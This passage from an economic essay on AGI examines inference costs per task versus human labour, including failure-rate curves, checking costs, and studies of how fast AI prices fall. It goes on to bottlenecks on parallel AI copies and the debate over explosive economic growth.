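The curves nearly agree on tasks of up to four hours, where there is plenty of data. At 40 hours, the cost on the highest curve is 140 times the cost on the lowest. Any claim about whether it would be affordable to have an AI with a four-hour horizon attempt a week's work therefore depends on the choice of curve.

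*How Fast Do Agents Rot? (2026)* offers some support for the constant rate. It measured how success fell as tasks grew longer, across 36 pairings of model and task type. Steady proportional decline fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, the model was nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. But the comparison didn't include a Weibull or log-logistic curve, so it can't show which of the three is right.

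### Whether another attempt helps

All of these costs assume that attempts are independent, so a model that has just failed a task is as likely as before to succeed on its next try. Suppose instead that a model always solves five out of ten 4-hour tasks and never solves the other five. Its success rate is still 50%, but a customer who needs one of the unsolved tasks done would never get it, however many attempts they paid for.

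METR's data suggest that real tasks lie between these cases. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of tasks that a model had attempted several times. Every attempt had the same result on 83% of these tasks, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. If tasks of the same length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant, this length would be a quarter of the ordinary time horizon. In METR's data, it was a little over two-fifths. Models repeat both their successes and their failures more often than those assumptions imply.

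This also affects how to read Hamilton's result. A success rate that falls slowly with task length might mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works, or that the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, each with a constant failure rate. Zhao proves that a single curve can't distinguish these explanations, then uses repeated runs to try to do so. If several assumptions that the data can't verify hold, the runs for five leading models in METR's earlier data were inconsistent with a constant or falling failure rate within tasks. In the later data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Human time may also be a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

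When retries are unreliable, a sensible customer tries the AI once and gives the failures to a person. If *p* is the chance of success,

**cost per finished task = cost of one AI attempt + (1 − p) × human cost**

For the 4-hour task, one AI attempt costs $12 and a person costs $480, so trying the AI once and hiring a person if it fails costs $252 on average. That is about half the cost of a person alone, though independent retries would average $24. For a 24-hour task with a constant failure rate, one attempt with the same fallback averages $2,907, which is $27 more than the $2,880 for a person alone. Unlimited retries would average $4,608. The very high costs in the table above therefore apply only to a customer who insists on having the AI finish the task.

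### The cost of checking

Somebody also has to notice that the AI has failed. If each check costs *v* dollars, the formula for a constant failure rate becomes

**cost per success = (c × t + v) × 2^(t/h)**

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, reports how long people took to check solutions to five real issues from METR's own code. The code's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per solution. Outside contractors took 8 minutes and agreed with each other much less often. At $120 an hour, a maintainer's check costs $7.

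In *GDPval (2025)*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, checking took much longer. Experts needed an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work, at a cost of $86. They were grading each question for the first time, so a manager who already knew the task might be faster.

With *c* = $3 and *h* = 4, as before, the cost per human hour is:

| Task length | Free checks | $7 checks | $86 checks |
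|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3.60 | $12 | $106 |
| 4 hours | $6 | $9.50 | $49 |
| 8 hours | $12 | $15.50 | $55 |
| 16 hours | $48 | $55 | $134 |

When each check costs $86, the AI has almost no cost advantage on a one-hour task, because the check takes longer than the work. Lower token prices would make little difference, since even a free model would only reduce the cost of a 4-hour task from $49 to $43 per human hour. The table understates the AI's cost on long tasks, which usually take longer to check than short ones.

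In an extreme case, one of the issues in METR's code required simple comments in ten files, which a maintainer could write in less than five minutes. AI models failed in all 30 attempts. At the average of 3.5 minutes per check, a maintainer would have spent 105 minutes rejecting their work.

Checking the AI's work costs little when a program can do it. When a program can't, a customer might skip the check if the AI were reliable enough, but it is hard to know whether it is. Ord notes that the estimated length of task that models can do with 99% reliability is one-twentieth as long under a Weibull curve as under a log-logistic curve.

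### Which person to compare with

Sources also disagree about what an hour of human work costs, though differences in pay matter less than one might expect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* reports that METR pays the people who test its tasks $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. The total is $75 to $250 an hour, a range that includes Ord's $120. If an AI did an hour's worth of human work for $3.60, the ratio of its cost to the tester's would be 0.05 at $75 an hour and 0.014 at $250.

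How well the person knows the work makes a bigger difference. On METR's internal issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor can do. If a job takes a contractor an hour, a maintainer might need only 3 to 12 minutes, which costs $7 to $24 at $120 an hour. An AI that does the job for $10 costs far less than the contractor but may cost more than the maintainer. The 5-to-18 range comes from only four issues in one codebase, so it could be very different elsewhere.

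The AI's cost compares more favorably if failed human attempts are counted. METR bases a task's length on how long successful testers took, and on many of its longer tasks fewer than half of testers succeeded. If a customer also had to pay for the failed attempts, the $120 hour would become $240 or more on those tasks. METR thinks many of these failures came from its payment scheme, which encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task, so an ordinary employer would probably see fewer.

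### Costs at larger budgets

Cost per hour is a suitable measure for tasks that are either finished or not, but much research consists of improving something step by step, with no natural end. For this kind of work, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI achieves more, and above it the person does.

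METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two frequent contributors suggested in interviews that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500, though it considers the figure very uncertain. It then gave AI agents a budget of more than $10,000 per run to improve a record from March 2026.

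The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people could have achieved about 4% with $10,000, so over the whole budget these two better agents cost roughly three to four times as much as people per unit of improvement.

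Tokens were a small part of that cost. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the spending in most runs, partly because METR's set-up let the agents run more experiments than they needed. A more efficient set-up would have reached the same results for less money, but METR doubts it would have raised the best result.

METR explains the pattern by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks them quickly and cheaply, but a second agent of the same kind finds no apples left within reach. This would explain why an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget doesn't achieve twice as much with $2,000. A sensible buyer would use the agent for the easy gains, then switch to people at a level of spending somewhat below the expenditure horizon.

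Newer models have done better on new problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight new tasks from AI research. A separate AI wrote all the code, and at least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time for experiments as the best expert on each task to reach the same score. The 95% interval ran from slightly less time than the expert to under a quarter as much. The model cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average.

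A thirtieth is close to Redwood's 3%, although the work is quite different. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and results that a computer can score, so checking costs little. Nobody had worked on these tasks before, whereas the NanoGPT agents started from a record that people had already improved dozens of times. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the model might do substantially better if as much were spent on it as on the experts. On METR's account, that depends on whether the model has already found all the improvements it can.

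## How quickly does a given ability become cheaper?

An AI that is too expensive to use today may be affordable in a year or two. How soon depends on how fast its price falls, and published estimates range from less than twofold a year to 900-fold. They differ so much partly because the "price of AI" can mean three things:

- **The price per token** is what a provider charges for each million tokens.
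- **The price per task at fixed quality** is the least a customer has to pay to reach a given standard, such as a certain score on a test.
- **The price of the best performance** is what it costs to run the most capable models of the day.

The price per token and the cost of a given ability can move in different directions. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Each token must therefore have cost nearly three times as much, even though the same result had become cheaper.

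### What the studies measured

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) tracks the price per token of reaching performance milestones, such as GPT-4's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. For each milestone, it fits a trend line to the prices of the cheapest models that had matched it. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score at 12 cents per million tokens. The trend line for this milestone falls 40-fold a year.

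Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The median was 50-fold a year, or 200-fold on data since January 2024. Miessler also cites these medians in *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap*. The fastest falls are based on little data. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond dropped from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months, but that trend is based on only four models. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls are also the most recent, so they may not last.

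PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats a figure from Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using models at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in about two years. Epoch AI's data contain the same starting and ending prices, $20 and 7 cents, so the Stanford figure is probably not independent evidence.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price per task. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the token prices of the time, which gave the cost of running the whole test. Then they fitted the equation

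**log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time**

where *c* is the rate at which the cost changes when the score stays the same. (They rescaled the scores so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%.) For models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The evidence is good for science questions, with 138 prices for 93 models, and thin for software engineering, with 21 prices for 19 models.

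The same study found that the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate of the price per task in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. They estimate that this price has fallen 13-fold each year since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they used five tests of mathematics, science and puzzle-solving, and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. Prices for other technologies have fallen much more slowly, by 1.84-fold a year for DNA sequencing, 1.51-fold for computing and 1.16-fold for lithium-ion batteries.

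*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds something closer to an official price index. It combines 21,024 list prices with one capability score for each model, estimated from 64 benchmarks, and tracks the price per token at constant capability across all the models on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026, this price fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of only 1.7. Other reasonable ways of estimating capability give annual declines of 29% to 59%.

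The price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. The rest of the saving came from new models that were more capable than older ones but cost about the same, so customers had to switch models to benefit. Zhu's index therefore fell in steps, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano came out. It did not fall between January and July 2026.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. One version of that index rose 36% a year and another fell 38%, depending on the months covered, but the margins of error are too wide to establish whether the price rose or fell. Zhu had only one token count for each model, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version.

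*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models by market tier and found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Models within a tier also become more capable over time, so these figures leave out much of the improvement in what customers get for their money.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens, at a fixed score | To early 2025 | Falls 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
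| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Since 2023 | Falls 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole test, at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens, at fixed capability, all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls 1.7-fold |
| Du | Tokens, by market tier | 2020 to 2026 | Falls 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole test, leading models | 2024 to 2025 | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

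### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the studies count how many tokens a task takes and others don't. Reasoning models often have low token prices but use many tokens, so comparing prices per token can overstate how much a customer saves. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's first one. Comparing prices per token can also understate the savings when newer models need fewer tokens, as in the FrontierMath example.

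The cost of an ability also falls faster when the ability is new. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, and 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, these rates would amount to 75-fold and 4.7-fold falls. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports one possible explanation, that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra until competitors catch up.

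The studies also differ in which models they count. Emberson and Roodman assume that customers always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers every model on sale, including those that are poor value. When Gundlach and colleagues included such models, prices fell little more than half as fast. But this difference can't explain the whole gap. In Zhu's data, even the price of the cheapest model in the top quarter of capability, as of January 2025, fell by only 57% a year.

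Part of the remaining difference may be due to the periods they cover. Zhu's index covers the first half of 2026, when prices stayed flat, and probably misses a large price cut by OpenAI on 30 July. Gundlach and colleagues leave out 2023, when the market was new and prices may have fallen unusually fast.

The per-task estimates are the most relevant to AGI, since customers pay for finished work. By these estimates, the price falls 5- to 13-fold a year. But they rely on tests with short questions, and developers may train their models to do well on these tests. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of real work may be falling more slowly.

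### From $3,000 to 52 cents

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that are easy for most people but were long very hard for language models. In December 2024, OpenAI ran a preview version of o3 on it, and Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since achieved a higher score for about 1/5,800 of that cost. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, verified its score of 98% at $0.52 per puzzle.

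By Ord's estimate of what a person would cost (less than $5), the AI's cost fell from at least 600 times the human cost to perhaps a tenth of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was available by March 2026, so the fall took about 15 months, a rate of roughly a thousandfold per year.

We shouldn't expect an AGI's price to fall that fast. OpenAI's run was a research demonstration, and its very high starting price left a lot of room for savings. Developers also had a famous and narrow target.

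On GPQA Diamond, o3 answered 81% of the questions correctly at 30 cents per question. Pplware reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, reached the same score less than 18 months later at 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop.

Luna also shows how quickly a leading model can be undercut on price. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By the end of July, Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20, or 12.5 times less. Latent Space notes that Luna at its highest effort setting scored 51 on a capability index, the same as GPT-5.4. The saving per task may be smaller, because models write more at higher effort settings.

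A model's price can fall by more than the cost of running it. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was cutting the price of Luna by 80% and of the mid-range Terra by 20%. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that improvements to its core software, many of them written by GPT-5.6 Sol, had lowered serving costs by 20%. That saving could cover Terra's price cut but only part of Luna's. The rest must have come from other savings or a smaller profit margin, and outsiders can't tell how much came from each.

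### How long would an expensive AGI stay expensive?

If the price falls by the same factor every year, the time until an AI costs no more than a person is

**years = ln(starting cost / wage) / ln(yearly factor)**

Suppose the first AGI costs $10,000 for each hour of human work it does, and competes with people who cost $100 an hour. If that cost falls tenfold each year, it will be $1,000 after one year and $100 after two. The table shows how long AGI would take to match the human cost at other rates and starting costs, including the $500,000 an hour that follows from Ord's exchange rate between training and inference.

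| Yearly factor | Where the factor comes from | From $1,000 | From $10,000 | From $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Zhu | 4.5 years | 9 years | 16.7 years |
| 3 | Better algorithms alone | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 7.8 years |
| 5 | Gundlach and colleagues, low | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 5.3 years |
| 10 | Gundlach and colleagues, high | 1 year | 2 years | 3.7 years |
| 13 | Emberson and Roodman | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
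| 50 | Epoch AI's median, per token | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |

How soon an AGI becomes affordable depends more on how fast its cost falls than on its starting cost. If the cost falls 10-fold a year, an AGI that starts out 50 times as expensive takes only 1.7 years longer to become affordable. If the cost falls 3-fold a year instead, the wait is about twice as long, whatever the starting cost.

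The price may not fall at a constant rate. If an AGI followed Emberson and Roodman's average pattern, its price would fall by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. If the decline slowed steadily between those rates, a price of $10,000 would fall to $100 in about 1.4 years.

An AGI also needs many abilities, which may become cheaper at different rates. Emberson and Roodman's figures imply that prices fall 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 9-fold in games. If half of the $10,000 pays for work whose price falls 10-fold a year and the other half for work whose price falls 3-fold, then after two years the first half would cost $50 and the second would still cost $556. The total would take about 3.6 years to reach $100, almost entirely because of the slower half.

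### What could slow the fall

Some of the savings so far can't continue indefinitely. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which sell for little more than the cost of the hardware because any company can run them. Their prices fell more slowly than those of closed models, which suggests that part of the overall fall came from competition reducing profits. That source of savings ends once prices are close to costs. After the researchers also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, prices still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. At that rate, the $10,000 AGI would take 4.2 years to become as cheap as the $100 worker, though cheaper hardware would shorten the wait.

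A shortage of chips or electricity could push prices up. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power is likely if demand keeps growing as it has, particularly for the long inputs that agents use. It expects access to the most capable models to become more expensive, while ordinary users move to smaller ones.

The longer a chip shortage keeps pushing up rents, the more it delays cheaper AGI. Suppose better software and chips would lower the AGI's cost 10-fold a year, taking it from $10,000 to $100 in two years. If demand triples chip rents once and they stay there, the wait grows by about six months. If rents triple every year, the cost falls only 3.3-fold a year and the wait grows to 3.8 years. Rents can't keep tripling for long without attracting investment in new chip factories and power plants, but both take years to build.

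A successful AGI could create a chip shortage. If it can do work worth $100 for $20 of computing, many companies will want to run it at the same time. While chips are scarce, their owners can charge up to what the work is worth, so the price of the AGI's work could stay near the human wage even as it needs less computing.

Costs may also fall faster as AI helps reduce them. GPT-5.6 Sol already helps OpenAI reduce the cost of running its models, and an AGI could presumably do more of this work. It could be worth using even at a high hourly price, because a software improvement that saves 20% on every use is worth a great deal to a company that spends billions on inference.

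### Epoch AI and Ord on how long the burden lasts

Ord expects inference costs to remain a burden because he thinks developers are running out of cheap ways to improve models through training and will have to rely largely on giving them more computing time for each task.

Epoch AI expects the cost burden to be temporary. It points out that Ord's study of what AI agents cost covered only models that were among the best when they came out, so the study couldn't show how the price of an ability changed afterwards. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If costs fall 10-fold a year, the same job will cost $500 two years later. If they fall 5-fold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it will cost $2,000.

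Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord looks at the cost of the best AI in each year and Epoch AI looks at the cost of one ability over time. Gundlach and colleagues' results show both trends. A customer who needs only the abilities of a skilled person can wait for the price of those abilities to fall, but one who competes with rivals to have the best available system has to pay for the leading model every year, and its price has been rising.

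Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that part of that rise comes from models taking on larger tasks, which use more computation. A person would also charge more for a larger task, so this part of the rise doesn't make AI less competitive. But benchmark questions stay the same size, so larger tasks can't explain why the leading models cost more to run on the same tests.

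Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how far progress depended on higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a constant cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall, which supports Ord. Higher spending mattered much less in mathematics and software engineering. If other kinds of work resemble those two fields, AI could keep improving at a steady cost per task, and the cost burden Ord describes would be smaller than he expects.

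### The $25 condition again

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% chance that inference would cost less than $25 for an hour of human work by 2043. If the cost falls by a factor of three each year, an AGI that starts at $10,000 an hour takes about 5.5 years to reach $25, so it would have to arrive by the middle of 2037 to get there in time. At Zhu's rate, the same fall would take almost 12 years, and the AGI would have to arrive by 2031.

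These trends make the 16% estimate look too low, unless AGI first appears only a few years before the deadline. The brain comparison behind it leaves out how quickly developers have found cheaper ways to get the same result. But nobody has measured how the price of a fully general ability falls, and a benchmark score is much easier to copy cheaply than the work of a whole profession.

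## How much do more copies and more speed add to what gets done?

If falling prices make it affordable to run a great many copies of an AGI, or to run them very fast, they could do far more intellectual work than people do now. Results might not grow in proportion, because drugs need trials, software needs testing, and researchers working in parallel can duplicate each other's discoveries.

### Why a hundred copies are not one fast copy

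Amdahl's law, which Sotala applied to computer processors, also applies to projects. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and an AI does the thinking *s* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

**1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Suppose 80% of the time a project takes is spent thinking and the rest is spent waiting for experiments, deliveries and approvals. If the thinking becomes 50 times as fast, the whole project goes 4.6 times as fast. However fast the thinking gets, the project can't go more than 5 times as fast, because the waiting takes as long as before.

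| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 50 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

Extra copies help only with thinking that can be divided into parts. A 100-day project might involve 20 days of experiments and 80 days of thinking, half of which has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the last. One copy running at 100 times the speed would do all the thinking in less than a day and finish the project in about 21 days. A hundred copies at ordinary speed would still need 40 days for the sequential thinking, so they would take about 60 days.

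The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used to compare AI agents with people, shows how heavily research can depend on doing steps in order. The Decoder counts 82 improvements that together made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4% each. More contributors could have tested more ideas at once, but they couldn't have tested an idea that built on a record before that record was set.

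More copies help as much as more speed when there are many separate projects. A hundred copies could each take one of the 100-day projects, and all the projects would be done on day 100. The fast copy could work on other projects while it waited for experiments, and would also finish them all by about day 100.

Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays the same. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that we should ask the same about intelligence, and called the answer the "marginal returns" to intelligence. He expected these returns to depend on the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Inference Magazine's 2025 essay *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes his forecast that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress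 in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

That is a tenfold acceleration, which is modest for millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If more intelligence could never raise it above tenfold, Amdahl's law implies that about a tenth of the time biological research now takes is spent on steps that better thinking can't shorten.

### When copies repeat each other's work

Even when copies can work in parallel, some of them will try the same things. Growth economists allow for this with an exponent, λ (lambda). It appears in a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI:

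**effective effort = copies^λ**

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many copies make only ten times as much progress, and a million times as many make a thousand times as much.

The owner pays for every copy, including those that duplicate work. If λ = 0.5 and each copy costs $3 an hour, a hundred copies cost $300 an hour and achieve ten times as much as one, so each unit of effective effort costs $30. Achieving a hundred times as much takes 10,000 copies, and each unit then costs $300.

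A single fast copy avoids this penalty because it keeps track of what it has already tried. On Dean's figures, running a copy five times as fast costs a little under six times as much. With λ = 0.5, it would take 25 copies at the original speed to produce five times the effective effort of one.

Nobody has measured λ for copies of an AI. It could be higher than for people if the copies share their results well. The NanoGPT contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and copies with a shared record of failures wouldn't need to repeat them. But copies of one model have had the same training, so they may think of the same things. In repeated attempts at the Erdős problems, for example, GPT-6 Astra sometimes solved the same one again while most of the others stayed unsolved. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) develops the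 apple-picking comparison that METR used to explain why another agent of the same kind adds little.

### The case for explosive growth

If AI could do nearly all the work people do, the whole economy might grow much faster. *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, defines explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, for at least a decade. Since output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year, that means roughly 20% a year. Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, gave it a 65% chance if AI automates the vast majority of tasks. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, gave it 10% to 20%.

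Besiroglu's argument relies on a point emphasized by the economist Paul Romer, that any number of people can use the same idea at once. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can duplicate everything it does and produce twice as much. But twice as many people also have more ideas, and each idea makes everyone more productive, so output more than doubles. A richer economy can support more people, who have still more ideas, and growth accelerates.

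On this account, economic growth stayed near 2% a year in the twentieth century because human populations can grow by only a few percent a year, however rich they are. Electricity and computers made workers more productive but didn't add workers. AI would remove that limit, because its owners could spend their profits on chips to run more AI workers. Besiroglu and his colleague Ege Erdil made this case at greater length in a paper for Epoch AI. According to Inference Magazine, they judged growth of more than 30% a year "about as likely as not" once AI can do every task.

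### The case against

Clancy replies with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which every new technology requires many different tasks. If machines take over half the tasks and do them instantly, the other half still take as long as before and limit the overall pace. Progress becomes twice as fast only if the people who did the automated tasks retrain and help with the rest.

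Now suppose that each year machines take over another 1% of the tasks, while innovation gets harder and each task needs 1% more work. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this resembles the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators without visibly changing the growth rate.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AGI in the same way. Most jobs include physical work, and robots may lag behind software. Crops need a season to grow, and drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress. Builders need planning permission, and doctors and lawyers need licences. People may insist on human teachers, performers and judges. Some intellectual work, such as advertising to counter a rival's advertising, adds little to total output. He doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but together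 they probably would.

Besiroglu answers that a world with a thousand times as much research effort would find ways around many delays. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of waiting for one to explode before building the next. Simulations could replace some experiments, and the potential profits would put pressure on regulators to change the rules. Clancy finds these answers speculative and points out that some of them assume AI is already very powerful. Parallel experiments also have the same weakness as parallel copies, because engineers can't use one rocket's failure to improve another launched at the same time.

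Besiroglu estimates that AI could raise output by a factor of 10 to 100 even if people still had to do 25% of tasks. In Clancy's model, the same 25% would limit the increase to a factor of four. The two results differ because they assume different things about how well a large amount of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). On Clancy's assembly line, σ is 0, because extra work at one station is useless without the others. As σ rises towards 1, a shortage matters less.

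With a standard production formula, we can compare the two positions. Suppose that all tasks count equally, AI does its tasks in unlimited quantity, and everyone moves to the fraction *h* of tasks that only people can do. Output can then rise by at most a factor of

**(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))**

For *h* = 0.25, the formula gives these results, where the growth rates show how fast output would rise if the change took 10 years or 50:

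| σ | Greatest rise in output | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (assembly line) | 4-fold | 15% a year | 2.8% a year |
| 0.25 | 6.3-fold | 20% a year | 3.8% a year |
| 0.5 | 16-fold | 32% a year | 5.7% a year |
| 0.7 | 100-fold | 59% a year | 9.7% a year |

Besiroglu's estimate implies that σ is between about 0.4 and 0.7. But the time AI takes to spread through the economy matters as much as σ. Even a σ of 0.25 gives a decade of explosive growth if AI spreads within that decade, while none of these values gives explosive growth if the spread takes 50 years.

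Inference Magazine expects AI to add 3% to 9% a year to growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end, based on its own model of how easily automated tasks can replace others. That would be extraordinary for a rich country but well short of explosive growth. The magazine also notes that earlier technologies spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920.

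### Growth and wages when computers can do all work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models where an economy ends up if AGI can do any work a person can and computing power keeps growing. Each task takes a certain amount of computing. Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, which is probably true of energy production and science. He calls the rest *supplementary*, which may include crafts and hospitality.

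In the long run, computers take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Leaving aside supplementary work that stays human, output becomes

**output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace human workers)**

where *A* is the output that one unit of computing power produces. The supply of computing keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so the human part becomes negligible. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power.

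The same equation limits wages. If replacing an accountant takes $20 of computing an hour, no employer will pay the accountant more than that. Wages stop rising with the economy, and the share of income going to workers falls towards zero. However, total wages don't fall below their pre-AGI level. If they did, people could set up a separate economy without AGI and earn what they earned before. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if people and machines also compete for other scarce resources, such as land.

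How wages reach that point depends on whether chips or algorithms are the constraint. If chips are scarce, computers take over tasks gradually as more computing becomes available, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If chips are plentiful but algorithms are the constraint, computers take over a task as soon as somebody discovers how to automate it, and the wages of the people who did it can drop suddenly.

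Restrepo also considers an economy in which computers do all the scientific work. If computing power grows at a rate *g*, output grows at

**g × (1 + 1/β)**

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β = 2 and computing power growing 20% a year, science adds another 10% and the economy grows 30% a year. Restrepo assumes that scientific effort involves no duplication. With λ = 0.5, science would add only 5%.

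Growth is fast in this example, but it doesn't accelerate. Restrepo concludes that AGI needn't cause a growth explosion, because that would require computing power to grow explosively too.

But he takes the growth of computing power as given. If the economy could instead always turn a fixed share of its output into chips at a constant price, more chips would lead to better technology, which would raise output per chip and make the number of chips grow faster. Growth would accelerate, as in Besiroglu's argument. Which result is closer to the truth depends on how quickly the world can build chip factories and power stations, and on whether AI can speed that up.

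### AI research, where copies compete with experiments

AI research seems the easiest field to accelerate, because its experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for crops to grow or patients to respond to treatment. Forecasts of rapid change often start with AI improving AI, and the improved AI then doing everything else. But the copies of AI that do the research need the same chips as the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training runs of its models.

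Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". The magazine argues that a lab should therefore run copies only if their ideas are better than those of its best researchers, because every chip that runs a copy can't be used for experiments.

Whether this is right depends on how many chips a copy needs. The Gemini researcher's guess would fit a rule in which progress rises with the 0.7th power of the computing used for experiments, since 10^0.7 is about 5. Suppose progress also rises with the 0.3th power of the number of researchers. A lab with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips, all of them running experiments, switches 30,000 chips to running copies that are as good as its researchers:

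| Chips per copy | Copies | Researchers and copies | Speed of progress, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 31,000 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 300 | 1,300 | 0.84 |

If each copy needs 100 chips, the switch slows research down, and the best number of copies is zero. Copies become worth running once they need fewer than about 43 chips each. But even at one chip per copy, 31 times as many researchers only slightly more than doubles the speed of progress.

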